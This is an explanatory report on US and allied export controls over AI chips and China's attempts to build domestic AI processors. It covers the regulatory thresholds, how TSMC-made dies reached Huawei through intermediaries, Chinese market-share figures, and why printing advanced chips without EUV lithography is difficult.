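# China's domestic AI chips and the power of US-allied compute controls

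## How the United States and its allies control access to AI computing power

Artificial intelligence requires computing power, or compute, which is the capacity to do enormous amounts of arithmetic quickly. Companies get it by installing thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, in data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most capable AI chips and to the machines and memory needed to make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which build some of those machines, have added their own restrictions. China has responded by working to make its own chips. The main companies in this effort are Huawei, a telecommunications company that designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker.

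AI uses computing power for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, while inference can be spread across smaller groups of chips. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to Chris McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire argues that computing power is the one element of AI in which the United States clearly leads China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gave a military reason for guarding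 that lead in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

### What counts as a chokepoint

A compute chokepoint is an input to AI computing that AI developers need, very few suppliers make, and nobody can replace soon, and whose suppliers answer to one state or alliance.

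A plain shortage fails this test because nobody controls who gets supplied. Data-centre builders in many countries wait years for large electrical transformers, but manufacturers on several continents make them, so no single government can cut off Chinese buyers in particular. Market dominance also fails the test, because customers can buy elsewhere. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, held 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Buyers who disliked Nvidia's prices could still buy a worse product from its American rival AMD or from Huawei.

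Nvidia and AMD both rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD therefore still depends on TSMC and ASML.

The fourth condition takes the most political work to maintain, because Dutch and Korean companies answer to their own governments. The US foreign direct product rule partly addresses this by extending US controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad if those goods are the "direct product" of American technology, software or equipment, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains. Almost all advanced chip factories use American tools, so the rule puts factories in Taiwan and South Korea partly under US jurisdiction. Where the rule falls short, the United States has to rely on diplomacy. It negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands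 to align their equipment controls, but differences in scope and licensing remained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to tighten the equipment controls and get the two allies to match them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

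"Soon" is also a matter of judgement. Given enough money and time, a large country can probably reproduce almost any industrial input, so the test is whether it can do so before it loses something important because of the delay. In AI, a delay of even two or three years covers several generations of models.

### From design software to rented computing

Engineers begin making an AI chip by laying out its transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and since then the industry's usual point of comparison, has about 80 billion transistors, far too many to arrange by hand. The main suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned and based in Oregon.

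The design then goes to a factory, which prints it onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the coated wafer, other machines etch material away or deposit more, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. ASML of the Netherlands makes nearly all advanced lithography machines. It is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the leading factories use to print their finest patterns and which China cannot buy. Japan's Nikon and Canon sell older types. Most of the etching, deposition and inspection equipment comes from three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which is why the controls needed Japan's cooperation as well as the Netherlands'.

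Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The figure no longer matches any particular measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. TSMC of Taiwan dominates production at the newest nodes, and Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States are well behind it in contract manufacturing. After printing a wafer, chipmakers saw it into individual pieces of silicon called dies. The H100's die is unusually large, about 814 square millimetres, so a wafer holds only about sixty. Some of those will have defects, and the share that works is called the yield.

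A logic die does the arithmetic, but it sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits right beside the processor to supply that data quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and Micron of the United States is the third large producer. Packaging joins the logic die and memory into one unit. According to the American think tank IFP, an H100 contains one logic die and five stacks of HBM, while its successor, the H200, has the same logic die with six stacks of a more advanced type. TSMC dominates this kind of packaging too, though specialists such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor share the work.

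Nvidia designs and sells AI chips but owns no chip factory. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put 2025 output at four to five million AI chips, according to McGuire. Many users don't buy chips but rent computing from a cloud company, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They send their work over the network to machines that stay in the cloud company's building. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns and operates a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

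EUV lithography, which has only one supplier in the world, meets the four conditions most clearly. Leading-edge manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory come close. Rented computing meets them less well, because running a data centre takes money and electricity more than rare know-how, and anyone who can obtain enough chips can open one. A government that wants to control the rental market therefore has to do so mostly by controlling access to the chips.

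### How regulators and analysts measure a chip

Export rules need a number that separates a restricted chip from a permitted one. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Blablová and Rahman list the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

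989 × 16 = 15,824.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is almost the same for both.

Analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated performance by that of one H100 and adding up the results. Nvidia's later B200, rated at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counts as about 2.3.

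Neither measure is a good guide to a chip's performance in use. Both start from the manufacturer's rated speed, but the H100 reached only 700 to 750 trillion operations per second in tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Blablová and Rahman cite. Both also leave out memory. Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, is rated at about 148 trillion operations per second and so counts as 0.15 of an H100. But Nvidia kept its memory fast, and inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 runs finished models considerably better than 0.15 suggests.

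### The controls from 2022 to 2025

American restrictions on Chinese chip companies predate 2022. Under the first Trump administration, BIS mostly restricted individual companies by adding them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Huawei and SMIC are on it. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule so that factories anywhere needed permission to use American technology to make chips for Huawei.

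The rule that BIS (2022) issued on 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. It covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain manufacturing equipment. It also required "U.S. persons", a category that includes American engineers working abroad, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. The performance threshold for AI chips was set at the level of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, but the rule restricted a chip only if it also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia cut the connection speed of its A100 and H100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second without reducing their processing power, and could keep selling them to China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

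In October 2023, BIS closed that loophole by dropping the connection-speed test, as the National Law Review describes, and adding a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The new rules restrict chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. The density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the limit, to get the same total power, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The H100's density is about 19, so the 1,600 limit applies to it, and its TPP is nearly ten times that limit.

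BIS also restricted some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for those of modest density. The 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800 but still allowed a slower chip with good memory, such as Nvidia's H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370. The rule also required exporters to get a licence before shipping restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the data centre was. BIS explained that Chinese firms might otherwise set up servers in other countries and train their models there. Renting time on chips that someone else owned remained legal, and BIS did not move to narrow that gap until November 2026.

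On 2 December 2024, BIS (2024) brought into force a rule that controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The rule also extended the foreign direct product rule to such equipment made by foreign firms. Because South Korean firms make most HBM, the new controls relied heavily on that extraterritorial reach. BIS exempted countries whose own policies matched those of the United States, which gave allies a reason to match them. Chinese designers could no longer buy HBM separately to mount beside their own processors, but it could still enter China inside finished chips that met the other limits, such as the H20.

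In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. The rule would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world. The United States and 18 partner countries would have had free access. Most other countries would have received chips through approved data centres and under national ceilings on total computing power, while China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed American models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the third-country route stayed largely open. Exporters could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied until BIS formally removed most of it in November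 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

In spring 2025, BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20, then in August approved its sale on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In May it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and it withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The exchange showed fairly directly that China can also use its control of a chokepoint as leverage.

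On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. The formal rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Tom's Hardware calculates in *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* that AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of 20,800, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above that chip. Every sale still needed a licence, and more powerful chips remained off limits.

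In a BIS statement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision, saying that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. McGuire thinks the decision gives away the advantage the controls had protected.

### Denial, conditions and observation

Whoever controls a chokepoint can deny supply, attach conditions to it, or observe who receives it. People arguing over these rules often conflate the three powers.

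Denial is the simplest form of control. The Netherlands does not license exports of EUV machines to China, and US rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC. Denial can work without the buyer's cooperation, but it requires every capable supplier to refuse to sell, and it gives the buyer the strongest reason to develop a substitute.

The H200 rule sets the most extensive conditions. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. The total computing power of the chips it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users of the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese recipient must describe its physical security, screen its customers and deny military users remote access. If it rents out the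 chips, it needs permission from BIS to pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users. The government also collects a quarter of the chips' value as an import tariff when they arrive from Taiwan for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether that charge is lawful, since the export-control statute forbids fees in connection with licences.

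Buyers will accept conditions on access to AI chips only if refusing would leave them worse off. A Chinese company has little reason to accept American screening if it can get a comparable chip at home or rent one in Malaysia with less scrutiny. The power to set conditions therefore depends on a credible threat to deny access, even when the seller would much rather sell.

Observation is the least visible of the powers, and it can exist even when no one is refusing to supply anything. A chip manufacturer sees the design it will make and knows who ordered it. BIS began using this in 2023, when it told manufacturers to treat an order from a Chinese-owned company as a warning sign if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 it went further with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*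 (2025), which requires manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or other evidence overcomes the presumption. The H200 rule extends observation to users by requiring exporters to submit a list of intended remote customers in China and seven other countries.

The controls have a mixed record so far. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million Ascend dies that went to Huawei through intermediaries after the controls were in force. TSMC says it complied with the law throughout. The factory was fully inside the American control system, so the failure was in identifying the customer. Part of the difficulty is that an exporter's liability depends on what it knew about the end use, which can give it a reason not to ask. Much of what BIS learns about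 the users of an H200 will come from the Chinese recipient, through an exporter that has an interest in making the sale. BIS promises to check the certifications, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it has had trouble inspecting licensed users inside China.

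## China's self-sufficiency policy and what counts as a domestic chip

The US and its allies rely on suppliers outside China to deny it chips, attach conditions to them and observe who gets them, so they lose these powers over any chip China can make without those suppliers. Beijing has worked towards that independence for more than a decade, and how close it has come depends on what "domestic chip" means. Officials, companies and market analysts use the phrase for anything from a processor that Chinese engineers designed to one that Chinese factories could keep making under a total embargo. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, meets the first definition but not the second.

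### Four meanings of "domestic"

A chip is *designed in China* if engineers at a Chinese company worked out its architecture and circuits. The 910C meets this definition because Huawei designed it, packaging two dies of its earlier 910B as one processor.

A chip is *fabricated in China* if a factory on Chinese soil made its dies. The factory can still be under foreign control, as with the plants where Samsung and SK Hynix make memory in China. Two 910Cs with the same specifications can differ in where their dies were made. SMIC makes Ascend dies on its 7 nm process, but Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them, opened several 910Cs in 2025 and concluded that their dies came from TSMC in Taiwan. The research firm SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp,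 said the same of "the vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs.

A chip is *made from Chinese parts* if the memory and other components in the package are Chinese too. The 910Cs that TechInsights opened also fail this test, because they contained high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and they would have failed it even with dies from SMIC instead of TSMC. The surrounding server may also depend on foreign factories. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say they believe that TSMC makes the switches linking Huawei's chips, on orders from shell companies, and that Huawei has also had its data-centre CPU made there. Unlike the finding about the dies, which TechInsights' work supports, these claims have no teardown behind them.

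The strictest meaning of "domestic" is *reproducible without foreign tools*, and it is the only one that amounts to self-sufficiency, the ability to keep making a product after all foreign supply stops. No 910C meets this standard. SMIC's factories rely on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the same SemiAnalysis passage. Under an embargo, those machines would keep running until they needed parts or repairs that nobody in China could provide, so output would probably decline over months or years.

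Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, uses "self-sufficiency" in the strict sense. In September 2026 he told reporters that China would pursue full self-sufficiency in chips and in the whole semiconductor value chain, and that he expected it to arrive "sooner or later", implying that China had not yet achieved it. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published the transcript as *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026).

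### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, when the extended foreign direct product rule took effect. The rule applied to Huawei and its affiliates, but other Chinese companies could still order 7 nm chips. TSMC had to either take their word that the chips were for them or check for itself.

The intermediary was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Sophgo, which was not under restrictions at the time, ordered a die as its own product. TSMC made it, and the same die later turned up in Huawei's processors. TechInsights found one in a 910B in October 2024. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List. Sophgo has denied doing any business with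 Huawei, directly or indirectly.

Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, heard from industry sources that the figure was over two million, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Each 910C uses two dies, so the lower count is enough for about a million processors and the higher one for almost 1.5 million, before packaging losses. In response to the 2025 teardown, TSMC said that the dies appeared to be the same ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and that TSMC had since stopped making them. Bloomberg reported the statement in a story reposted on a Chinese-language forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

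In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its stockpile of TSMC dies within nine months, by which time they thought SMIC could make enough to replace them. If that forecast was about right, most Ascend processors from the second half of 2026 onwards are fabricated in China as well as designed there, though still using foreign lithography machines.

### Industrial policy before 2022

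China's government was subsidising chipmakers long before the United States restricted AI chips. In June 2014 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published guidelines for developing the integrated-circuit industry, and in September the government set up a national investment fund, known in the industry as the Big Fund, to carry them out. The fund buys shares in chipmakers, equipment firms and design companies rather than giving them grants. Its money comes from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies, and its first phase raised about 139 billion yuan. *Made in China 2025*, a State Council plan from May 2015, set targets for ten high-technology sectors. Chinese producers were to supply 70 percent of the core components and basic materials that the country's manufacturers needed by 2025.

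Several of today's AI chip companies date from those years. Cambricon grew out of a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016. Huawei launched the Ascend series in 2018, according to a Caixin Global timeline (2025). Alibaba and Baidu announced AI chip projects the same year.

American pressure began to rise at about the same time. In April 2018 the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American parts for breaking sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and ZTE had to halt its main operations until Washington lifted the ban that summer. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. TSMC could still supply Huawei, because the listing covered foreign-made goods only if American content exceeded a set share of their value. In October 2019 the Big Fund opened a second phase of about 204 billion yuan. BIS then cut off TSMC's supply to Huawei in two steps, in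 May and August 2020.

Funding did not reliably produce factories. A company in Wuhan that had promised a 7 nm production line collapsed in 2020 without making a chip, and in summer 2022 anti-corruption authorities investigated several senior managers connected with the Big Fund.

### Industrial policy since 2022

In May 2024 the Big Fund opened a third phase with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, more than the first two phases combined. The six largest state-owned commercial banks invested in the fund for the first time. One early investment, which Patel and colleagues put at $2 billion, went to the memory maker CXMT.

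The newer part of the policy targets buyers. In 2025 local governments sped up construction of computing centres, many of which came with an implicit instruction to "buy Chinese", according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). That September, regulators barred China's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. The ban included the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). A day later, Tencent announced that it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware, and Huawei set out long-term plans for faster chips, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). When Washington approved the H200 for export three months later, Beijing held up imports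 of that chip too.

Officials have put similar pressure on chipmakers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they were telling companies that wanted approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The government has not published the rule, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment is often not available. AI processors are made on those lines, so the quota does more for self-sufficiency in older kinds of chip, at least for now. It does give Chinese toolmakers revenue and experience that they can use to develop more advanced machines.

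### The other designers

Huawei is by far the largest of several Chinese suppliers. The market research firm IDC counted about four million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, 1.65 million of them from Chinese companies. Reuters also saw IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, which TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises. The table uses both sets of figures. Where IDC gave only units for 2025, the percentage is those units divided by the total.

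| Company | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | not reported |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | 2% | 3% |

T-Head and Kunlunxin began as suppliers to their parent companies, which run some of China's largest clouds. Cambricon has to win its customers, and an important one is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier, which Fortune (2025) reported alongside Nvidia's troubles with export licences. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate the country's AI servers, but Cambricon was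 still behind T-Head in IDC's count for the first half of the year.

Moore Threads and Biren are younger and smaller. Both make graphics processing units (GPUs), the flexible type of chip that Nvidia sells, whereas many of their rivals make application-specific chips, which do a narrower range of calculations more efficiently. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* (Cao, 2026) describes the choice between the two as the central design debate in the Chinese industry. A former head of Nvidia's China business founded Moore Threads in 2020. Biren designed its first processor for TSMC's 7 nm process and lost access to that factory in October 2022, so it was domestic only in design. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Biren's revenue reached $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, up nearly 2,000 percent from a year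 earlier. The percentage is so high because sales a year earlier were only about $9 million. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

Each of China's many chip designers has its own programming tools, so a developer who has adapted a model to one company's chips has to redo much of the work for another's. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at Moore Threads, called that cost "too high" in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) and said the industry wanted one set of code to run on all domestic hardware.

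### What market share measures

*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls. Blablová and Rahman put the share at 90 percent. It fell to 55 percent in 2025 and 34 percent in early 2026, but for several reasons this fall doesn't measure how quickly China is becoming independent.

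IDC sorts chips by brand, the loosest of the four meanings. An Ascend with two TSMC dies and Korean memory adds as much to the Chinese share as one built from local parts. This could greatly affect the 2025 figures. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. At one die for each 910B and two for each 910C, that is around two million dies over the two years, fewer than were in the TSMC stockpile. Some of the stockpiled dies will have been lost in packaging, and SMIC certainly supplied some of the dies Huawei used, so nobody outside Huawei can give the exact mix. But Huawei accounted for about half of all Chinese-branded shipments in 2025, and quite possibly most of its processors that year contained Taiwanese silicon.

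Chinese chipmakers' market share also rises when a competitor has to leave. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, which implies a loss of more than 500,000 units. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, an increase roughly half the size of Nvidia's loss. If Nvidia had sold nothing, the Chinese share would have risen to nearly 100 percent without any additional Chinese chips. On these numbers, the overall market looks flat at about two million cards in the half-year, the same pace as in 2025. Xu says supply in China falls far short of demand.

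A count that treats a top Nvidia processor and a modest inference card as one unit each can put Chinese companies ahead even when most of the computing power comes from elsewhere. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether they included the much more powerful B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Li (2026) makes both points in the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

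At the same September session, Xu claimed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. He said that data on Nvidia's share had become hard to collect and that Huawei was using its own. He did not say what period he meant, or whether he was comparing units, revenue or computing power. IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead by about 106,000 units for January to June. Xu and IDC could both be right if Huawei moved ahead over the summer or measured something other than units. Xu also said Huawei had no plans for a broad expansion abroad because it could not make enough chips for customers at home.

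### Did the controls cause the push?

Critics of the controls often argue that the United States brought this competition on itself. Huang has said that the policy forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of the latest restrictions, Chinese experts predict that they too will speed the move to local chips. The argument needs three premises:

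1. China's effort to build its own AI chips increased after October 2022.
2. It would not have increased, or not nearly as much, without the controls.
3. Chinese chipmakers already had money and engineers. What they lacked was customers, and the controls supplied them.

There is plenty of evidence that China has increased its effort. The third phase of the Big Fund is about two-thirds larger than the second. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. However, much of the spending on equipment went to foreign suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands tend to match American equipment controls months late, if at all, and Chinese companies have used the gap to order years' worth of machines. These purchases are a real effort to secure supply, but the machines need foreign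 parts, so they can raise output without much increasing self-sufficiency in the strict sense.

The premise that China would not have pursued its own AI chips without the controls is much weaker. The Big Fund, *Made in China 2025*, Ascend and Cambricon all came before the AI chip controls of October 2022, and the first two also came before the ZTE and Huawei cases. Each phase of the fund was larger than the last, including the one that opened three years before the controls. Patel and colleagues think Beijing would have wanted its own hardware anyway. They compare this to how China pushed out Google in the 2010s and built up its own internet companies.

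A defender of the argument can reply that the policy record shows China wanted self-sufficiency for years, but not that it treated the goal as urgent. Xu's explanation partly supports this reply. He said self-sufficiency was inevitable because Chinese people would not accept a future in which others decide whether they can have a product. People worry about that far more once it has happened to them. But it first happened to Huawei in 2019 and 2020, so by this reasoning the earlier measures are at least as responsible for the urgency as the 2022 rules.

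*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as Washington intended. They also became more likely to drop other Chinese customers that the controls did not target, and had trouble finding replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion. The study mainly examines the cost to American firms, so it can't show how much harder Chinese companies worked. But it does support one step of the argument, since American suppliers gave up more of the Chinese market than the law required and left that business for others to take.

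A study cited by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington found that American controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". This is evidence that restrictions can stimulate the companies they target. It is unclear how far the finding applies to AI chips, because the study period ends before Huawei lost access to TSMC, and better innovations at many firms do not amount to a working 5 nm factory. Later studies will also find it harder to measure the effect of the 2022 rule, because such research usually compares firms affected by a restriction with similar firms that were not, and this rule applied to all of China at once.

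The premise about customers explains why a decade of subsidy had produced so little. Before the controls, Chinese cloud companies bought from Nvidia because local chips were slower and required them to rewrite their software. That left local designers without large users to find faults in their products or revenue to pay for the next generation. Once the best Nvidia chips were unavailable, cloud companies had more reason to buy local ones. The growth at Cambricon and Biren fits this account, as does IDC's finding that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers it tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Chen Jing, a technology analyst quoted by Global Times, thinks the effect will last because developers who have adapted their software to domestic hardware have less reason to switch back.

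But Beijing also steered customers to Chinese chipmakers. Its September 2025 ban covered chips that the United States was willing to sell, and Chinese officials instructed companies to "buy Chinese". Beijing could have used the same powers in 2018, but its companies would have lost more, since they would have given up Nvidia's best products instead of versions with reduced performance. The strongest argument for the controls as a cause is probably that they reduced what Chinese companies lost under protectionism.

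The controls also limited what Chinese companies could sell to their new customers. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that memory restrictions would hold Huawei to about 300,000 910Cs in 2026, although SMIC could make enough dies for more than five million. Huawei's 572,000 shipments in the first half of the year show that the limit was looser than they expected. Xu still describes supply as the constraint and does not expect it to catch up with demand in China before about 2029. Chinese chipmakers in 2026 already have more orders than they can fill, so further restrictions on Nvidia would give them little additional incentive.

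Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China offers a rough test of whether the controls were driving the push for self-sufficiency. If they were, relaxing them should have weakened it, but Beijing kept pressing companies to buy local chips, and Chinese shipments kept growing. The ambition may never have depended on the controls. Or the controls may have had an effect that relaxing them does not undo, because a buyer who has lost a supplier once will plan for losing it again. Such buyers got more reason for caution in November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of that generation of data-centre products there in a single quarter. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that Washington usually eases the controls for a while and then revokes the licences.

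## Making advanced processors without extreme ultraviolet lithography

Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies is probably gone, so the company depends mainly on SMIC for its silicon. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints dies with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that TSMC also used for its first 7 nm chips. DUV machines can produce a 7 nm processor and, with enough effort, something fairly close to a 5 nm one. The extra effort lengthens production and causes more defects. Defects ruin a larger share of large dies, and AI chips have some of the largest dies made.

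### How lithography prints a circuit

Chipmakers coat a wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light hits it. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the pattern of a mask onto the resist at a quarter of its original size. A chemical washes away the exposed resist, and etching machines cut into the areas it no longer covers.

Light spreads out as it passes through a fine pattern, which limits the detail a scanner can print. Engineers write the limit as

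smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines, or roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as resist quality and mask design. Engineers have spent decades reducing k1, but it cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure.

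The most advanced DUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In air the numerical aperture can't exceed 1, so these machines keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35 and gives them the name immersion scanners. At the lowest possible k1, the formula gives

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33:

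0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10.2 nm.

In production, factories stay somewhat above these limits, at around 40 nm for immersion and 13 nm for EUV.

The short wavelength makes EUV machines very hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even an excellent mirror loses about 30 percent of the light, and less than 3 percent remains after ten reflections, so the source has to be extremely bright. Potkin reports in *Exclusive-How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a Reuters investigation from December 2025, that EUV machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. An ASML EUV machine costs around $250 million.

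### Printing one layer in several exposures

The tightest metal lines on SMIC's newest process, N+3, repeat every 32.5 nm, according to a SemiAnalysis teardown reported by Tom's Hardware. An EUV scanner could print that half-pitch of about 16 nm in one exposure, with a comfortable k1 of 0.40. To do the same, an immersion scanner would need a k1 of 0.11, which is less than half the physical minimum of 0.25.

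Factories get round the limit with multiple patterning, which divides the work of printing one layer among several rounds. In the simplest version, the factory

1. splits the layer's pattern between two masks, putting every second line on each;
2. prints the first mask and etches its lines into a hard protective film;
3. coats the wafer with fresh resist and lines it up again in the scanner;
4. prints the second mask's lines into the gaps and etches those too.

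Each exposure then only has to print lines twice as far apart as the finished ones.

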